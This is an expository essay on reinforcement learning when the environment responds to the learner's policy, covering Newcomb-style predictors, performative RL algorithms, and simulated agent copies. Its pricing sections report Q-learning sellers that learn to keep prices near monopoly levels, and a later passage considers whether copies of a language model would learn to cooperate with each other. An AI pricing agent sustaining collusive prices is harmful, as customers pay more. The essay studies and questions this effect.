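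### An agent that already knows the rules

An agent that knows how the predictor works can calculate what each policy would earn without trying it. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests such an agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents that can't assign a probability to every possibility. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses and judges each policy by its expected reward under the worst of them.

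In the Newcomb test, the open box contains 1, and the closed box contains 10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. If a policy one-boxes with probability p, a predictor with accuracy α forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The slope of the average reward with respect to p is 10(2α − 1) − 1 = 20α − 11, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent compared a grid of policies and chose the best one in every case, one-boxing above 0.55 and two-boxing below.

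The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so, as they state, it had nothing to learn. When everything is known, the worst case is also the expected case, so any agent that maximized expected reward over policies would have done equally well. The test therefore supports comparing policies, but it isn't evidence for the worst-case rule or for the agent's ability to learn about a predictor.

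The agent did learn in another test, where the environment didn't respond to its policy. It chose between two arms, and in risky worlds the more rewarding arm sometimes caused a loss of 1,000. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, the agent's catastrophe rate was 4 percent, compared with 65 percent for a greedy Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1 percent. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a greedy Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

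### Stable policies and optimal policies

Performative reinforcement learning studies learners that don't start with this knowledge. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced the framework, in which rewards and transitions depend on the policy the learner has deployed, and defined two goals. A performatively optimal policy earns the most when the environment's response to it is included. A performatively stable policy is optimal in the environment that results from deploying it, with that environment held fixed. In the Newcomb problem, always one-boxing is optimal and earns 10, while always two-boxing is stable and earns 5. Stability is close to ratifiability, a property of the policies that value learners can settle on.

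Mandal and colleagues show that the two goals can differ even with a single state and two actions. Suppose that when the policy takes action *a* with probability θ, the reward is 0.5 − 0.2θ for *a* and 0.5 + 0.2θ for *b*. Never taking *a* is stable and earns 0.5 a turn. Taking *a* a quarter of the time earns an average of 0.525, because it raises the reward for *b* to 0.55, even though the reward for *a* is then only 0.45.

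The usual way to look for a stable policy is repeated retraining. The learner deploys a policy, lets the environment respond, computes the best policy for the new environment as if it were fixed, and deploys that. In the Newcomb problem, a learner that starts by one-boxing finds the closed box full, so it switches to two-boxing. The box is then empty, but two-boxing is still better, so the learner keeps two-boxing. In the smooth version of Death in Damascus, retraining never converges. The man alternates between staying and fleeing, and meets Death each time.

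Mandal and colleagues stop such cycles with a penalty on policies that concentrate on a few states and actions. For a single decision, the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared action probabilities. In Death in Damascus, each round of retraining then multiplies the difference between the probability of staying and 1/2 by −10/λ. With λ = 20, a man who starts by always staying will stay with probability 0.25 after one round, then 0.625, then 0.4375, approaching the ratifiable 1/2. With λ below 10, the swings grow until he again alternates between always staying and always leaving.

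They prove that retraining converges to a stable policy of the penalized problem under two conditions. The environment's rewards and transitions may change at most in proportion to the change in the learner's behaviour, and the penalty must be strong enough:

λ > 12 × S^(3/2) × (2εᵣ + 5Sεₚ) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, and εᵣ and εₚ measure how sensitively the rewards and transitions respond. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and an εᵣ of only 0.01, the condition requires λ to exceed about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a penalty this large would far outweigh them, and the learner would mostly spread out its behaviour. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker penalties may also work.

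Each round of retraining is also an offline learning problem. The learner's only data on the new environment comes from the policy it has just deployed, so the guarantee for finite data needs an overlap assumption, as off-policy evaluation does.

### Aiming for the optimum

Repeated retraining can't find the best policy in the Newcomb problem because the only stable policy is to always two-box. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead estimates the true slope of reward with respect to the policy by deploying slightly different policies. If the current policy one-boxes with probability p = 0.5, the learner tries p = 0.55 and p = 0.45, which earn 7.75 and 7.25. Dividing the difference in reward, 0.5, by the difference in p, 0.1, gives the correct slope of +5.

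With many states and actions, their algorithm picks random directions in which to change the policy, deploys a pair of policies for each, and averages the results to estimate a slope. It then moves the policy part of the way towards the actions that the slope favours. It adds a bonus for randomness and keeps every action's probability above a minimum, so that both policies in a pair are valid.

Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm gets as close as desired to the optimal policy for the reward plus the bonus. They assume that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits each state often enough, and that the bonus is large compared with the environment's response. If the bonus is too small, the guarantee leaves a gap that grows with the strength of the response.

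The size of the bonus changes which policy is best. Suppose we divide the Newcomb rewards by 15, so that they lie between 0 and 1 as the proof requires, and use a discount factor close to 0. The condition then requires a bonus coefficient of at least 3.8. With a bonus that large, the best policy one-boxes only 52 percent of the time and earns 7.6 instead of 10. This problem doesn't need the bonus, since the average reward rises steadily with p and the estimated slopes lead to p = 1 without it.

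The number of policy evaluations grows with the fourth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. The error in each evaluation must also fall to about a quarter of its previous level. In a simulated environment, the algorithm did better than repeated retraining, whether or not the score included the bonus.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the missing terms from a model of how the environment responds. In the notation used for the ordinary policy gradient, the corrected slope is

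∇J = average of [sum over steps t of γᵗ × {(Gₜ − V(sₜ)) × (∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) + ∇log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)) + ∇r(sₜ, aₜ)}]

P stands for the transition probabilities and r for the rewards, both under the current policy. The ordinary gradient leaves out how they change with the policy. In the Newcomb problem, ∇r is 10 for both actions, which is the missing +10. If we instead treat whether the box is full as part of the state, the same 10 comes from ∇P.

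Basu and colleagues write the theorem with the action's advantage where this formula has Gₜ − V(sₜ). Read literally, their version would lose the transition term, because an action's advantage doesn't depend on which state follows and the slopes of the transition probabilities sum to zero. Their algorithm avoids the problem because it estimates the advantage from the actual return, which does depend on the next state.

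They claim that the algorithm converges to optimal policies, but their proof shows less. For environments whose rewards and transitions are specified functions of the policy's weights, the proof allows the return to remain about R/(1 − γ) below optimal, where R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, that gap could be 10, when all possible returns lie between −10 and 10.

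The experimental results are more encouraging. Basu and colleagues compared their algorithm with two retraining methods in a grid world, using 20 runs of 1,000 rounds. Its average return rose from around 0 to about 18, or 11 with a bonus for randomness. The retraining methods made no notable progress, although one of them settled on an almost unchanging policy. Basu and colleagues say the grid world is the only benchmark available for such algorithms, so there is little evidence on how these algorithms would do elsewhere. Their algorithm also requires knowing how the environment's probabilities change with the policy's weights, which Chen and Huang treat as unknown.

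### When the environment responds abruptly

Slopes are of little use when the environment's response jumps. Suppose the predictor fills the closed box whenever p is above 0.5. The average reward is then 15 − 5p above the threshold and 5 − 5p at or below it. A learner that starts at p = 1 and follows the true slope lowers p, and its reward climbs from 10 to almost 12.5, then drops to 2.5 when p reaches 0.5. Lowering p further still raises the reward, so the learner ends at p = 0 with a reward of 5. A learner that tried policies at intervals of 0.1 would choose p = 0.6 and earn 12.

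*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) shows that a learner can reach a form of stability without any smoothness assumption if it can use a mixture of policies, drawing one at random for each episode. The environment responds to the policy drawn. To build the mixture, the learner runs an algorithm called Hedge, which keeps raising the probabilities of actions that have done well, and stores the policies that Hedge produces along the way.

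A mixture of policies can be stable even in the version of Death in Damascus that has no ratifiable policy, where Death goes to Damascus only if the man's chance of staying there is at least one half. Suppose the man picks with equal odds between a policy that stays with a chance of exactly one half and one that stays with a chance just below it. Death then goes to each city half the time. Any policy would earn about 5 on average across those two environments, so the man can't gain by changing. No single policy earns more than 5 either.

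In problems with several states, Mandal distinguishes local from global stability. Both measure how much a rival policy could gain if the environment kept responding as it did to the learner's policies. Local stability weights the rival's gain in each state by how often the learner's policies visit that state, while global stability weights it by how often the rival would visit. A mixture of policies can therefore be locally stable even when a rival could gain a lot in states the learner rarely reaches.

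A learner can always achieve local stability, with a remaining gap that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Mandal gives an example in which every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transitions can shift only a limited amount between any two policies, the learner can get within a margin of global stability proportional to that limit. No algorithm that learns only from the episodes its own policies produce can remove this margin entirely.

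Stability is still the wrong goal in the Newcomb problem. An agent that sometimes one-boxes could gain by two-boxing instead if the contents of the boxes stayed fixed, so the only stable policy is to two-box every time.

### Predicting what an untried policy would earn

A learner could save trials by generalizing from the policies it has tried to others. In 2020, Jean Harb and colleagues proposed a network that takes a description of a policy, instead of a state, as input and estimates that policy's return. The learner can then adjust the policy to raise the estimate without collecting new data.

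This idea could help when the environment responds to the agent, because the training returns already include that response. In Bell and colleagues' problem, a learner that tried p = 0.2 and p = 0.4 would earn 6 and 7. A straight line through these results correctly predicts 10 for p = 1, even though that policy is far from both of the ones the learner tried.

The prediction can be wrong for the same reason as the value of an untried action. If the predictor fills the box when p is above 0.5, a learner that tries p = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 earns 12, 11.5 and 11. A straight line through these results predicts 15 for always two-boxing, which actually earns 5. The learner would discover the mistake if it tried the policy it predicted to be best, but not if it had to commit to a policy without a trial.

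### What policy trials cost and what the predictor can see

Testing whole policies takes more trials than testing actions because there are far more policies. An agent with 20 states and two actions has 40 action values to learn but 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If the environment is fixed, one trial of an action in a state improves the estimate for every policy that would take that action there. A trial no longer does this if the environment responds to the policy. A learner can avoid trying every policy by comparing pairs of policies to estimate the gradient of the return, but it may find only a local optimum.

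Trials also have to last long enough for the environment to respond. In a lending example from Basu and colleagues, the population's average credit score moves a fixed fraction of the way, each period, towards the level that the bank's approval rate implies. Suppose a predictor's forecast of one-boxing likewise moves 10 percent of the way towards the agent's current p each turn. If an agent that has always two-boxed tries one-boxing, the closed box is empty at first. The agent's average reward is 4.9 over a trial of 16 turns, which is less than the 5 it earned before. The average is 5.1 over 17 turns and approaches 10 over a very long trial. A learner that used trials of 16 turns or fewer would therefore reject the best policy.

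A longer trial doesn't help if the predictor can't see which policy is being tried. Suppose a learner one-boxes throughout a randomly chosen share *q* of its trials and two-boxes throughout the rest. If the predictor sees which policy is running, the one-boxing trials earn 10 and the two-boxing trials earn 5. If it knows only *q*, the closed box is full in a share *q* of both kinds of trial. One-boxing trials then earn 10*q* and two-boxing trials earn 5 + 10*q*, so the learner again concludes that two-boxing is worth 5 more. Mandal assumes that the environment reacts to the policy drawn, and notes that an environment that reacts to the mixture would need a different model.

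The learner could respond by comparing different values of *q*, since always running the one-boxing policy earns 10. But a predictor might also forecast the result of that comparison and fill the box according to the policy it expects the learner to settle on. The box's contents would then be the same whether the learner was trying one-boxing or two-boxing, so two-boxing would earn more in the trials whatever the predictor had forecast. To learn the right value of a policy, the learner needs an environment that responds to a trial of the policy as it would to permanent use.

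## Do real learning systems meet environments that respond to their policy?

Newcomb's predictor is imaginary, but real learners face an environment that responds to their policy when their rivals also learn. Programs that set prices are the best-studied case. If a rival lowers its price after the learner does, it is reacting to an action, and the learner can allow for this by including recent prices in its state. But if the rival gradually changes its whole pricing rule because of how the learner usually behaves, it is responding to the policy, and the learner's table of action values doesn't represent that response.

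### Sellers that learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated a market with two sellers of similar products, each using its own Q-learning program. In every round, both programs chose one of 15 prices at the same time. The state was the pair of prices from the previous round, so each program's table of action values had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95, and the rate of random exploration fell towards zero. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no model of the market.

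Each product cost 1 to make. At the competitive price of about 1.47, neither seller could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. The sellers' joint profit was highest at the monopoly price of about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. The result was between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In their main setting, it was 85 percent with two sellers, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

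They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. The other seller cut its price in the next round, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the first seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that had no memory of past prices or gave little weight to future profits gained little over the competitive level.

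Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude in the economist's sense, in which the threat of punishment keeps prices high. If so, the values they learned for undercutting are correct, because they include the profit lost when the rival retaliates.

### Updating only the price charged

High prices can also appear when punishment is impossible. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two programs selling an identical product that cost 2 to make. The seller with the lower price got every customer, and equal prices split the customers evenly. The programs had no memory of past prices and counted only the current round's profit. They chose among 100 prices up to 10, always taking the one with the highest estimated profit. The estimates started between 10 and 20, above the highest possible profit of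 8, so the programs explored because of the optimistic initial values described earlier.

The researchers varied only what a program learned from each round. Some programs updated their estimate for the price they had charged and left the others alone, as Q-learning does. Others knew the demand and saw the rival's price, so they could calculate what every other price would have earned and update all 100 estimates. A third group knew only that customers don't buy more at a higher price. If such a program charged 8 and sold nothing, it could infer that 9 would have sold nothing either and lower its estimate for 9. Each version ran 100 times:

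| What the program updates | Lowest final price | Median final price | Highest final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 5.06 | 8.34 | 10 |
| Every price, from known demand | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Any price it can correct by knowing that higher prices don't sell more | 2.03 | 2.13 | 3.84 |

The competitive prices in this market are 2.03 and 2.13. The programs that could calculate the profit from every price reached 2.13 after about 105 rounds, while those that updated only one estimate took up to 4,600 rounds to settle. A longer paper by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing*, also varies the weight on future profits. They report that the updating rule is still likely to matter when sellers care about the future and remember past prices.

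### How outdated values keep prices high

In one of these runs, both sellers settled at 8.89 and earned about 3.45 each. A seller that moved one step down to 8.79 would have won every customer and earned 6.79, but it didn't move because its estimate for 8.79 was too low. Suppose that estimate started at 15, and early in the run the rival charged less whenever this seller tried 8.79, so the seller earned nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, each such attempt lowers the estimate by 10 percent, so after 14 attempts it is 3.43. The seller then prefers 8.89 and never tries 8.79 again, even though the rival no longer undercuts it.

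The estimate was reasonable when the rival's prices were low. Unlike the Q-learner that had never picked up the $10 bill, the seller had tried the action, but only before the rival changed its behaviour.

Random exploration doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies epsilon-greedy Q-learners without memory in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. While both cooperate, each learner's estimate for cooperating is close to 3. Random defections earn 5, so the estimate for defecting rises until the learners switch to it.

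Suppose both learners are defecting, with estimates of 4 for defecting and still 3 for cooperating. Mutual defection earns 1 per round, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for defecting falls below 3 after four rounds. Cooperating would now earn 0, but a learner that hasn't tried it during those rounds still values it at 3. Both learners go back to cooperating, which makes the outdated value correct again, and the cycle restarts.

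Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what the other does, so their estimates have similar errors at similar times. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the same mechanism can keep prices up in a market like that of Asker and colleagues. The coupling disappears if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for example by calculating what the untaken actions would have earned. Such learners end up playing only undominated actions, meaning actions that no alternative beats in every case. In the prisoner's dilemma, both defect and earn 1.

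Better estimates of untaken actions therefore make both learners earn less. Similarly, the greedy learner that one-boxed first in Newcomb's problem did well because it never learned the value of two-boxing. In a market, though, customers gain from the better estimates.

### Punishment or missing trials?

The practical importance of these simulations is disputed. *Artificial Collusion*, a 2022 working paper by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, analysed the inner workings of the algorithm and found "no immediate reason for alarm". The later journal version argues that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective, and that the simulations commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

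The timescale objection is serious. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. With a new price every five minutes, that is about eight years, though profits start to rise well before then. Programs could train in a simulator first, but what they learn there may not work against their real rivals.

It is also unclear how many sellers use such programs. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, in which more than a third of vendors had automated their prices. But automated prices can follow a fixed rule. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing. It also describes simulations in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

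The most detailed test of the punishment explanation is in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the market used by Calvano and colleagues, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. Prices were again high, about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-round price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

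But a forced price increase set off the same reaction. When one seller raised its price to the monopoly level, the other cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, and then both returned to normal. In nine pairs out of ten, the two tables led back to the same long-run prices from every possible starting point. The return after a price cut is therefore weak evidence that the programs punish undercutting. In another test, the programs faced a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price forever. Of the programs, 77 percent undercut it within four rounds.

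Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They found that after small forced price cuts, both sellers' prices fell further before recovering, and they thought a system drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do this. Their argument is less convincing for a table of 225 states, where neighbouring entries can differ widely and prices needn't return directly.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan for each seller against its partner's finished table. On average, this plan earned 17.5 percent more discounted profit than the seller's learned policy, and in all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by switching. This is consistent with the finding that undercutting once and then returning to the learned policy loses money. An action value depends on the policy followed afterwards, so the same price cut can make money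 as part of a plan that anticipates the partner's reactions. The sellers never discovered such plans because, as exploration shrank, they stopped visiting the states those plans would lead to. The entries for those states kept their starting values or reflected only a few trials.

These figures seem to conflict with those of Calvano and colleagues, who found that both sellers were playing best responses in about half their sessions and that the average loss was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the earlier check as covering only one-step changes at the prices the sellers reached. The average gain from the best plan also depends on training, and it fell to 10.4 percent when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule.

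*Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep high prices once they stop experimenting, and a lower bound on the probability that such prices emerge. Sellers that punish undercutting pose a different problem for a regulator than sellers that have never learned to undercut profitably, even though high prices harm customers in both cases.

### Cars that yield and feeds that learn

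Outside pricing, the argument that learners face policy-dependent environments rests more on plausible examples than on measurement. Bell and colleagues' motivating example is driverless cars. Suppose that when someone cuts in, a car gets a reward of −1 for yielding, because it loses time, and −3 for refusing to yield, because of hard braking and risk. A learner that estimates the value of each action after someone has cut in will correctly choose to yield.

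Now suppose that half of all drivers cut in front of a car with a reputation for always yielding, but only a tenth do so to a car that never yields. The average penalty per encounter is then 0.5 for always yielding and 0.3 for never yielding. These numbers are invented, and a larger penalty for collisions would reverse the result. Bell and colleagues' evidence comes from theorems and small simulated games, not traffic. To measure the effect, a company would have to run fleets with different yielding policies long enough for other drivers to notice.

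Recommendation systems raise a similar question. A user who watches one gardening video and is then shown gardening videos for a month may stop clicking on videos that only mildly interest her. The recommended videos may have changed her taste, which is an effect of the system's actions that a learner can track by adding her viewing history to the state. Or she may have worked out how the system reacts to clicks and chosen her clicks accordingly, which is a response to its policy. A click log from a single recommender isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, because all its users were adapting to the same system.

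### Environments that simulate the agent

Researchers can make an environment respond to the policy by giving the environment a copy of the agent, as Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues do in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments generalize Bell and colleagues' Newcomblike decision processes, because the reward may depend on what the agent would do after any history, including one that never happened.

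In one of these environments, the agent enters a series of rooms, a quarter of which contain a button. Pushing it earns 1, and leaving it alone costs 1. In a room without a button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment asks a simulated copy what it would do if there were a button, and the agent loses 1 if the copy would push and earns 1 if it wouldn't. If the agent pushes buttons with probability *p*, its average reward per turn is

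0.25 × (2*p* − 1) + 0.75 × (1 − 2*p*) = 0.5 − *p*

In every room with a button, pushing is worth 2 more than not pushing, yet the best policy is never to push. It earns 0.5 a turn, while always pushing earns −0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard methods for 100,000 steps, five times each:

| Method | Average reward per turn | Equivalent chance of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
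| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C, a policy gradient method with a critic | −0.498 | 100% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

The last column applies the formula above to their results. The four methods learned at different speeds and explored different amounts, but all did worse than an agent that pushed at random, which would average 0.

Alexander and colleagues also tested a change to the agent, which they call a reality check. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. This never affects an agent's behaviour in an ordinary environment, where its history is always genuine, but it makes a copy with a false history very predictable.

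One test of the change used an environment that rewards the agent for acting as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. The environment simulates this with a copy of the agent. The copy soon receives a history containing an action it wouldn't have taken, so it freezes, and the agent then only has to learn to repeat one action. When this environment was combined with a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the change significantly improved both DQN and PPO over 10,000 episodes. It also helped in a variant that rewards the agent for acting as if it had half its learning rate.

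The improvement comes from simplifying the copy, and the agent learns nothing new about its own policy. The reality check shouldn't help with the button, because the copy's history there contains only actions the agent really took.

An earlier experiment seems to show ordinary learners coping well with Newcomb's problem. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined an underwater robot that must decide whether to repair an oil leak while someone else decides about a second leak. Repairing costs 2,000 if the other also repairs and 4,000 if not. Leaving the leak costs 1,000 if the other repairs and 3,000 if not. In the Newcomb version, a prediction matches the robot's own choice with a fixed accuracy α:

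expected cost of repairing = 2,000α + 4,000(1 − α)

expected cost of not repairing = 3,000α + 1,000(1 − α)

The two are equal at α = 0.75. Over 10,000 steps, averaged across 50 runs, SARSA learned to repair above that accuracy and not to repair below it, and chose roughly at random near it. But this predictor matches the action the robot actually takes, so the robot faces an ordinary fixed environment. The experiment doesn't test a predictor that tracks the policy.

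### Does being alike help?

If learners could take into account that they resemble one another, two sellers with the same program might keep prices high for that reason alone. Pricing experiments test this by giving sellers new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired sellers from different sessions, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered as the programs kept learning, in less than a tenth of the original training time. In Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's experiment, which left learning off, sellers with new partners charged 13 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, compared with 67 percent with their old partners.

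Prices depended on a pair's shared history, not on the sellers' similarity. All these sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings, so if similarity had kept prices high, pairing sellers from different runs would have kept them nearly as high. According to *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), sellers don't need to be alike to collude, since unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

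Meyer and colleagues also let robots learn in a prisoner's dilemma version of the oil leaks. The robots learned not to repair when each received only its own costs, but learned to repair when both received the sum of the costs. They were equally alike in both cases, so the difference came from the rewards.

Two copies of one language model are more alike than two pricing programs because they share every weight, but policy gradient training on each copy's own reward should still teach them to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, as in the earlier example. A language model may have learned to cooperate from human writing or from its instructions, so finding that copies cooperate wouldn't refute this. A better experiment would train the model on its own rewards, once against a copy of itself and once against a different program that cooperated as often as the copy did at each stage of training.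 If the training took the similarity between the players into account, the model would learn to cooperate more with its copy.

The same difficulty arises when language models set prices. A model that has read about price wars could keep its price high without learning anything from the market. Such a model also has no direct counterpart to the stale table entries that explain the Q-learners' prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso limit their claims to learners with tables and leave open whether neural networks learn to punish undercutting.

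### How large the effect is beside ordinary error

In the market that Asker and colleagues simulated, estimation error mattered more than the rival's response to the policy. Correcting the estimates for prices not charged lowered the median price from 8.34 to 2.13. A seller with accurate estimates could not have earned more on its own against a rival that always responds with its most profitable price. If the seller charges 2.13, the rival matches it, and each earns about 0.065. If the seller charges 2.23, the rival earns 0.13 by undercutting it but only 0.115 by matching, so it undercuts, and the seller earns nothing. Both sellers would earn more at a higher price, but only if they raised prices together and neither undercut the other.

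The button environment is the opposite case. The learners' preference for pushing is correct, but it makes them earn up to 1 point a turn less than the best policy. More trials would only strengthen that preference. But Alexander and colleagues built this environment to produce that conflict, so the size of the conflict is weak evidence of how often deployed systems face one.
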